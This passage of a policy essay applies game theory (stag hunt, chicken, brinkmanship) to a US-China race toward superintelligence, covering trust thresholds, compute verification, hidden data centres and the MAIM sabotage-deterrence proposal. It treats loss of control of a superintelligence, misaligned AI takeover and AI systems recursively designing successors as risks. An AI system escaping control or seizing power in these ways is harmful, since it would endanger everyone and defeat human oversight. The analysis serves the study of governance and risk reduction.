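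The last danger is that the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to defeat their own country's courts, legislature and police. An American victory might therefore lead to AI-enabled lock-in under American officials. Racing makes this more likely because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight.

All three dangers threaten even a state that races alone, so they lower T as well as P. If T falls below R, the game becomes a stag hunt.

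Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough to bring this about. That doesn't seem to follow, because a small risk lowers T only a little. How large the risk must be depends on how much the state wants to win.

### A mistake in the payoff table

The paper's payoff table does not show a stag hunt. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 2 and the racer gets 0.

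| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Harmony |
| With T and S exchanged | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The printed payoffs make restraint the better move whether the rival holds back (10 against 0) or races (2 against 1). The text beside the table describes a stag hunt, in which racing is the better response to a rival who races, so Katzke and Futerman presumably transposed the 2 and the 1.

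The slip matters mainly because one of their arguments fits the printed game, harmony, better than the intended stag hunt. They suggest that two states could trust an agreement once each had shown the other that it was reliably rational, since neither would then have a reason to break it. That is true in harmony, but in a stag hunt two perfectly rational states can still both race.

### How much trust is enough

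Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, restraint is worth *p* × R + (1 − *p*) × S, and racing is worth *p* × T + (1 − *p*) × P. Restraint is better when

p × (R − T) > (1 − p) × (P − S).

The left side is what the state would lose by racing against a rival that held back, weighted by the chance that the rival does hold back. The right side is what it would lose by holding back against a racer, weighted in the same way. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

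p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With the corrected payoffs, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 8), or one ninth, so a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is 50 per cent in the stag hunt based on Clifton's numbers and 33 per cent in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final matrix.

The difference between the payoffs for mutual restraint (R, 10) and mutual racing (P, 1) does not appear in the formula. It is 9 in every row below, yet the threshold runs from 11 to 90 per cent. Katzke and Futerman, however, conclude that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an article adapted from their paper, argues more broadly that states will tolerate more imperfection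 if the consequences of racing are worse.

| R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −7 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −71 | 90% |

A wide gap between the two equilibria lowers the threshold if the cause of the gap also makes racing alone unattractive, or makes mutual racing almost as bad as being left behind. War, loss of control and a coup at home could do both, so the conclusion follows from the paper's premises. Fear of lock-in raises the threshold because it lowers S, the payoff from holding back while the rival races. A state that expects permanent subjection if it misjudges its rival may need to be nearly certain that the rival will hold back before it does so itself.

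An example in the paper shows how high the threshold can go. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stands aside, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a state might knowingly risk human extinction for its own security. The example also implies that the United States would stand aside only if the chance of China building one fell below 10 per cent, which is a trust threshold of 90 per cent. The example leaves out the risks of war and a coup. If these raised the total risk of racing to 60 per cent, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

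### How fear can start the race

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe. A government that intends to hold back might still build a huge cluster of chips in case its rival cheats. The rival sees the cluster but not the intention, so it has reason to build its own. The first government then takes the rival's cluster as evidence that it was right to worry.

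Each side also has to guess what the other believes about it. Suppose state A is 95 per cent sure that B would rather hold back, but sees a one-in-five chance that B distrusts A enough to race anyway. A then puts the chance of B's restraint at 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. A holds back if its threshold for restraint is 11 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, A races, and a B that reasons the same way races too, even though both may have preferred restraint.

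Jervis found that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A technology that gave its first owner a decisive advantage would by definition not meet the first condition. It might well not meet the second, since the same chips could train a system to defend networks or to attack them. Relations between the United States and China don't ease the dilemma either. In September 2026, ahead of a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

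### Pledges and costly signals

One remedy Katzke and Futerman propose is a conditional pledge, in which A commits to holding back if B does too. If B believes the pledge, its best response is to hold back, and A then has no reason to break its word.

It is hard to make B believe the pledge. With the corrected payoffs, a state that has already decided to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races, so it has a reason to make the same pledge as an honest state. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but concede that no realistic commitment could outweigh a state's survival.

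In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but neither agreement gives either government much evidence about whether the other is trying to build decisive AI.

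The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how a state can show that it is trustworthy when an untrustworthy state could make the same promises. His answer is a costly signal, a step that a state willing to cooperate would take but one planning to exploit its rival would reject as too great a sacrifice or risk. A well-known example is Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

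Suppose that state A in an AI race could send a signal that would persuade B to hold back instead of racing. If A has the corrected stag-hunt payoffs, it will hold back too, and its payoff will rise from P to R, a gain of 9. If A secretly has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 3 and P at 1, it will race against a trusting rival and gain 2. A signal that lowered A's payoff by 5 would show B which payoffs A has, because A would gain from sending it only if it had the stag-hunt payoffs.

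But if the dishonest state values permanent rule at 100, deceiving its rival is worth 99, and it will sacrifice more to be trusted than the honest state would. A large sacrifice therefore doesn't show that a state is honest. The signal has to reduce the state's ability to race, for instance by moving its chips to sites where foreign inspectors can switch them off. A dishonest state would then give up its chance at permanent rule, while an honest one would give up an option it did not intend to use. The honest state would still be worse placed if its rival raced after all, so it might reasonably move some of its chips first and wait for its rival to do the same.

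### What inspection adds

Verification helps because it gives each state evidence about the other. It can also give a state time to respond if that state has been too trusting.

To see how good the evidence must be, suppose that inspectors find a violation with probability *d* and never accuse an innocent state. If a state's trust in its rival was *t* before the inspection, a clean report raises it to

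t / (t + (1 − t) × (1 − d)).

Take a state that starts with only 20 per cent trust:

| Trust threshold | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 11% | None, as 20% trust is already enough |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 97% |

Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification would be enough is therefore right for a state in the middle row, but almost useless to a state in the last row.

If a state catches its rival cheating in time, it can start racing too, so both get P instead of the cheat getting T and its victim S. In the earlier example with a threshold of 90 per cent, S is −71. If inspectors catch a violation early nine times in ten, the average payoff from trusting a cheat rises from −71 to −6.2, and the average payoff from cheating falls from 2 to 1.1. The threshold then drops to about 45 per cent.

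### Why states rarely agree to it

States have accepted little inspection, despite its usefulness. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments refuse access to their territory because it would reveal too much else. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman reject the explanation that states fear secret cheating, since a government can always prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access.

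Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor notices with probability τ and withdraws the benefits of the deal, worth *G*. Success would bring the arming state *N* more than it gets from the deal. Leaving aside the discount for payoffs that come later, the state keeps the agreement if

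(1 − λ) × τ × G + k ≥ λ × N.

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, arming costs nothing and the monitor notices half the failures, the deal survives as long as *N* is no more than 4.5 times *G*. More access raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, but it also improves the monitoring state's chances in a war. Beyond some point that state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned, so sometimes no level of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

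Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide. It believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its refusals left other governments suspicious, which contributed to the war of 2003.
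- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The most successful agreements covered only large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspectors in the rare cases where the inspectors would learn little else.

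In a stag hunt, this means two states can both want restraint and know how to prove it, but still race because the proof is too dangerous to give.

### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies used for arms since the early modern period by how easily an observer could tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armies and economies used them. Inspectors need to see more when the two kinds of use look alike, and they learn more than the host wants them to know when the technology is widely used.

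| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

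A change in technology can make an arms agreement easier to verify, as it did with missiles. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet space launches used the same boosters and sites as the missile programme, and only inspectors could have told the two apart. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

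Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right-hand cell, which they call the "dead zone", because a military system's purpose is hidden in its code and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the harm is done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it is no use against a rival's bid for permanent rule.

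Katzke and Futerman use the same framework and accept its conclusion about AI in general, but think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build one would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it does not exist. They add that states could limit what inspectors learn by keeping military AI in separate buildings.

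The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Inspectors would visit existing data centres rather than a superintelligence, and companies and armies depend on the chips and code in those data centres. The first half also has a problem, because companies build the largest data centres for commercial reasons, and a model meant to automate research may differ from a bid for superintelligence only in how far its makers take it.

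An agreement could limit the amount of computation in any training run. Inspectors would then only have to count operations, which is easier than judging anyone's purpose. But the limit would also forbid large civilian projects.

### What inspectors could find

Verification has to establish two things: that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that there are no hidden ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods that states could combine:

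| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Open to circumvention until research progresses |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Open to circumvention until research progresses |
| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Open to circumvention until research progresses |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon, but depend on how loyal the violators' staff are |
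| Interviews with staff | Could start soon, but depend on how well people lie |
| Intelligence services | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Governments could send inspectors to known data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful because physical access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. However, the methods closest to ready also reveal the most, because they rely on physical access, which Coe and Vaynman found states unwilling to grant.

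Engineers are trying to ease this trade-off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need to check these records against the rules. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include American and Chinese researchers, discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both governments will take further research and testing.

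Hidden data centres are harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a site's size by the number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, that would match its computing power. Satellites reliably find sites of 10,000 or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one study behind that figure, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site equivalent to 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

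These figures apply only if nobody is hiding anything. If a state tried to conceal its work, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace most of the others, but about a million would remain untraced.

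Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs. Four proposed agreements would cap training runs at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would pass the strictest cap in about three days and the loosest in about eight years. With 100,000 chips, passing the loosest would take less than ten months. A cheat could therefore break a strict cap long before anyone found the site. Breaking a loose cap would take a bigger site or more time, but a loose cap doesn't help if a smaller run is enough to build a decisive system.

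An agreement could also restrict research, since better algorithms reduce the computing power a cheater needs. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and it calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable". Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting later experiments, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and testing them at large scale takes more chips. Inspectors could also watch the people involved, who probably number in the tens of thousands. Watching people will help less as AI systems take over the research, because copies of a program are much harder to find than scientists.

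This work supports Katzke and Futerman's view that states could monitor a very large project, at least for now, but it does not justify the confidence that a state with a 90 per cent threshold would need.

### A state that wants to win

Assurance does not restrain a state that wants to win so much that it will race whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman assume, without claiming it is true of every state, that states seek security rather than dominance, because advocates of a race usually justify it as self-defence. That assumption is fair in a reply to those advocates, but it is not evidence of what Washington or Beijing wants, since a government that planned to dominate the world would also describe its project as self-defence.

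The question would matter less if inspection were very good. As Coe and Vaynman point out, if monitors detected every violation at once, neither side would need to trust the other or care about its ambitions. The question matters most for the kind of verification that is likely to be available. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation early two times in three. Between two states that wanted only security, a clean report could raise trust from 50 to 75 per cent, which would often be enough for them to cooperate. A government that valued ruling alone at 100 and mutual restraint at 3 would still cheat unless it faced a penalty of more than 48.

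## Chicken and the case for commitment and brinkmanship

Fear of disaster might restrain a government when assurances about its rival's behavior cannot. In chicken (T > R > S > P), a state holds back once it believes that the other will keep going, so no inspectors are necessary. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it won't stop, but if both commit to continuing, they get the outcome that both rank last.

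### When yielding beats racing together

Whether a state would yield depends on which it considers worse, living under a rival's decisive advantage (S) or the outcome of a race between them (P).

If one state races alone and loses control of its superintelligence, the state that held back suffers too. A shared catastrophe can therefore lower the payoff from staying out as well as the payoff from joining the race, and the choice between them depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, competition makes developers careless, so a second racer can add a great deal. If instead any developer is about equally likely to lose control, joining adds little danger, and a state that stays out gives up its chance of winning for almost no reduction in risk.

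The risk of war is another reason two states could do worse if both race than if one yields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. By yielding, a state would avoid the risk its own racing would add, but some risk might remain because a state that has fallen behind may be more tempted to attack.

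*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a model in which states consider defeat by a rival as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper describes this assumption as probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. That preference supports the case for chicken but isn't sufficient, because a state that joins the race might win it, so P is an average over victory, defeat and disaster. When disaster is unlikely, the same preference can make racing more attractive, because losing the race is less bad.

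Coming second might also do less harm than people suppose. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear attack. Disarming a well-prepared nuclear power in one blow would require an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, China or the United States could lose the race and still refuse demands on vital matters. However, his argument lowers T as well as raising S, because a lead that cannot subdue a nuclear power is a poor reason to risk catastrophe. If T fell below R while S stayed above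 P, the game would be harmony.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why states might race even when the danger is very high. It starts from a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and otherwise leads to a disaster costing *D*. If acting costs *I*, a strike pays only when the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

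With a 10 per cent chance of success, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize would have to be worth more than 910 to justify a first strike. Doubling the damage raises that to 1,810, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AI race, *D* has no effect on the decision, because waiting doesn't make a state any less likely to suffer the disaster. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument. Everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so states accept the risk as part of competing and see defeat as the worse outcome.

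Both arguments depend on the assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. That is true if the rival would build the same system with the same care either way, but not if it would slow down to make its system safe once it had no one to race. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between rivals.

Yielding also becomes less attractive the longer and harsher the rule that follows. A state might well accept losing some influence to avoid a dangerous race, but it might not accept AI-enabled lock-in. Like a team with an enmity of 1 in Armstrong's model, a ruling party might consider its own removal as bad as a disaster, even if most of its citizens did not.

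### Throwing out the steering wheel

Each side in chicken wants the other to yield. Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear bargaining, studied how a player might make that happen. His best-known suggestion, which Payne recounts in *AI Arms and Influence*, is that a driver in a game of chicken should throw the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must then choose between swerving and dying.

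In Clifton's matrix, once A can no longer yield, B gets −1 by yielding and −10 by racing. B therefore yields and A gets 1, so A benefits from giving up an option. The tactic fails if B doesn't see A's commitment, thinks A can reverse it, or has already committed to racing.

A government might bind itself by publicly promising to finish its project, if breaking the promise would ruin the leader who made it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a stronger version, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotages its AI projects. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated system of mutual threats. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders often dislike commitments that prevent them from changing course.

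Suppose each state can commit to not yielding before the game begins, without knowing whether the other has done the same. If only one commits, the other yields. If both commit, they collide. If neither commits, they play the original game, choosing their moves at random, and each gets −0.1 on average.

| Whether to bind oneself | B keeps its options | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its options** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
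| **A binds itself** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The choice of whether to bind oneself is another game of chicken, played before the original one. In the equilibrium where both states choose at random, each binds itself about 11 per cent of the time. The total chance of disaster is then about 2 per cent, twice what it was without the tactic, and each state's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.2. Both are therefore worse off than if neither could bind itself, although either would gain from being the only one able to do so.

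A larger prize adds to the danger. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that in the random equilibrium of chicken, mutual aggression approaches certainty as T grows without limit. If racing alone is worth 100 in Clifton's matrix instead of 1, each state holds back only 8 per cent of the time instead of 90, and both race 84 per cent of the time. Governments don't choose at random, so it is more natural to read these figures as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do. They still suggest that a chance of permanent rule could cancel much of the caution that fear of a shared disaster would otherwise produce.

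### A threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to cause a catastrophe on purpose is hard to believe, so Schelling proposed threatening to create a risk of one instead. He imagined two people roped together on a clifftop. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by dancing so close to the edge that he might slip and drag them both over. Payne mentions as an application Richard Nixon's "madman" theory, which holds that a leader can gain by seeming erratic.

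With Clifton's original payoffs, if running a risk *r* of disaster were certain to make the rival give way, a state would accept it as long as

(1 − r) × 1 − 10r > −1,

which means any risk below 18 per cent. If yielding were worth −5, the limit would be 55 per cent. The state with more to lose by yielding can therefore go closer to the edge. Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the sides bid by running a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. By this logic, a state that expected permanent subjection would bid very high, and if both states expected it, neither might stop in time.

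The risk added by each step can look small. Suppose every further step carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Holding on for one more step is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 9 per cent chance of giving way at that step. After ten steps, the combined risk is 18 per cent, the most either state would have accepted at the outset in exchange for certain victory. But the risks already taken don't affect the next decision, so both may keep going.

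Payne worries most about governments handing such decisions to machines because people are too slow. An AI with the power to escalate would frighten an opponent, since even its owner could not be sure what it would do. If its owner could no longer intervene, it would also commit its side to a course of action, like a driver in Chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. If both sides switched on such a system, the fear would serve no purpose, because the machines would not feel intimidated as people do, and nobody could predict when one would back down.

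### Sabotage and the risk of war

The same tactics apply to a narrower contest, in which one state starts a project that could give it a decisive advantage. Its rival can accept the project, or sabotage it and risk a war. The first state wants its rival to accept the project, the rival wants the first state to stop, and both want to avoid war.

Suppose acquiescing costs the rival 8 and war costs it 20. Sabotage works 60 per cent of the time. If it fails without starting a war, the builder carries on and the rival loses 8 anyway. With *w* as the chance that sabotage leads to war, its average cost to the rival is

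20w + (1 − w) × 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 + 16.8w.

This is less than the loss from acquiescing only if *w* is below 4.8 / 16.8, or about 29 per cent. Above that, the rival would do better not to carry out its threat, and a builder that knows this can ignore the threat.

| Cost of acquiescing | Chance that sabotage works | Sabotage pays if the risk of war is below |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | 17% |
| 8 | 60% | 29% |
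| 8 | 90% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 13% |
| 16 | 60% | 71% |
| 20 | 60% | 100% |

In the last row, acquiescing is as bad as war, so the rival gains from sabotage unless war is certain. A rival that fears lock-in has more to lose by acquiescing, which makes its threat of sabotage more believable.

Suppose success is worth 10 to the builder, stopping is worth nothing and war is worth −20. If sabotage is certain, building is worth (1 − *w*) × 0.4 × 10 − 20*w* on average. This is negative only if *w* is above 17 per cent, so at lower risks the builder goes ahead anyway. The rival can therefore deter the builder without bluffing only when the risk of war is between 17 and 29 per cent. If success were worth 20 to the builder, the lower limit would also rise to 29 per cent, and no level of risk would both deter the builder and leave the rival willing to act.

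Each side therefore has a reason to change the risk of war. A builder that wants to be left alone could raise it by promising to retaliate or, in one of Mueller's examples, by placing its facilities near civilians. People who want the threat of sabotage to be believable should want to lower it. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they would favour remote data centres, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

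### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that sought it. Deterrence was one of three parts of the paper's strategy, alongside keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

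In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in reply to critics. A state that built a superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it and endanger everyone if it didn't, so other powers would have good reason to stop the project in either case. The greatest danger would come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors.

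The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching device. Under MAIM, states threaten to act before the danger arrives, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to arrangements that are easier to verify.

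*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a regime can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states can already sabotage each other's frontier projects, because these depend on huge facilities and fragile supplies of chips. To preserve this ability, they would discourage states from protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as an escalation. They also want states to discuss red lines, respond in stages, and accept inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers the regime likely to be safer than an international arms race, but warns that states could still build misaligned systems under it.

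In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja write about deterrence and preemption and never mention chicken, but the logic of MAIM suggests that interpretation. Wildeford and Delaney, who treat China as the rival and the United States as the builder, summarise two of the proposal's premises: China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China. The first premise implies that the rival will not swerve, at least at the risk of war it expects, and the second gives the builder a reason to swerve. MAIM therefore needs the players to be unlike each other at the critical moment, because the threat would lead to a collision if both were equally determined.

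*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that, under a few assumptions, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons is a stag hunt, since each side would rather not use them if the other doesn't. MAIM might also come to resemble a stag hunt if inspections made both sides confident that neither was seeking dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see one advantage in reaching that point through deterrence, which is that each state slows the other down, so neither has to speed up.

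### Where to draw the line

AI development has no trigger for a response as clear as a nuclear attack. A builder could advance in small steps, none of them quite worth a war, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing" problem. *Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that drawing the line at fully automated research would be too late, because systems that are good at ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and even their developers cannot reliably predict what the next one will be able to do. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

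Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to respond. If that proved wrong, inspections could support an earlier line. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems inclined to test the threshold. Mueller partly agrees, because an explicit line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, but he also thinks that explicit lines make threats more credible.

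The comparison with cyberattacks probably makes MAIM look more workable than it is. A country knows when it is bringing down another's power grid, but a developer may reach automated research through a long series of ordinary improvements. A vague threshold can deter only those who realise they are approaching it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. They say that if talks fail, the first mild acts of sabotage would show the builder that it had crossed a line. This threat leaves something to chance, because the builder might take the warning as an attack.

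### What the rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to track one another's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Wildeford and Delaney add that even when a project is visible, observers might not be able to tell how dangerous its systems are. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early, and warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

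If the rival in the example above sees only a one-in-three chance that a project is a real bid for dominance, its average loss from acquiescing falls from 8 to 2.7. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the risk of war is below about 8 per cent. A cautious government would hold back in most such cases, and the builder could exploit its caution. But a frightened one might treat the one-in-three chance as a certainty and attack a project that threatened nobody.

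Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair point, since a state might well attack in panic even without a doctrine. But they also want states to be more accepting of sabotage in self-defence, which would presumably make a mistaken attack easier to order.

Abecassis argues that the plan for getting better information is circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state that cannot see what its rival is doing doesn't know when to carry out the threat. To get inspections this way, it might have to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by suggesting that deterrence could begin with ordinary espionage and lead to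 formal inspection later. They also doubt that states would accept inspection without some pressure. The dispute is over whether espionage is good enough to start the process.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection published under her name, also fears ambiguity but reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got. A faster and more open race could then be more stable than a slow one. MAIM would slow the race, so it might lengthen that period unless inspections made the two sides' progress much clearer.

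### Whether anyone would carry it out

The rival has to be able to do enough damage. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. In war games he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both continue more slowly. A state that wanted to do more would have to threaten targets outside the AI industry, which makes a larger war more likely.

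The rival must also be willing to carry out the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney conclude that the builder could deter the rival. China's leaders might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, in which case they would swerve. The rival would also have to break a norm, because governments have so far seen AI training as legitimate business and an attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

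Rehman and colleagues make a different objection, that the threat may give the builder little reason to stop. The builder loses its project whether it stops or is successfully sabotaged, so it might as well try. The worked example supports this, since with no risk of war, building is worth 4 on average even when sabotage is certain, while stopping is worth nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a builder that presses on. The builder would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it also refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". They doubt that a state would press on and refuse to negotiate if it expected this response.

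The cost of the project does help their case. If sabotage is certain and success is still worth 10, a cost of 5 turns the builder's average gain of 4 into a loss of 1, even with no risk of war. But if success is worth 100, the builder gains 35 on average at the same cost. Abecassis suspects that delay alone would not deter a state that saw world dominance within reach. The deterrent would then have to come from the sober next steps, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not say where those steps would stop.

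MAIM's proponents have a good answer to one objection. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an identifiable attacker and weapons that survive a first strike, and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. But a state that aims to stop a project doesn't need to survive an attack first, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a builder, even one that would never learn who was responsible.

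### The later debate

Delaney later broke the argument for MAIM into three claims, with China once more as the rival, and put a rough probability on each:

| Claim | Probability if the claims before it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally | about 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

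Multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down. This is the outcome in Chicken where neither driver swerves, though it would not always mean war, since the Americans might continue in better-protected facilities. Delaney also notes that the claims affect one another. China would be less likely to act if it expected a fierce American response.

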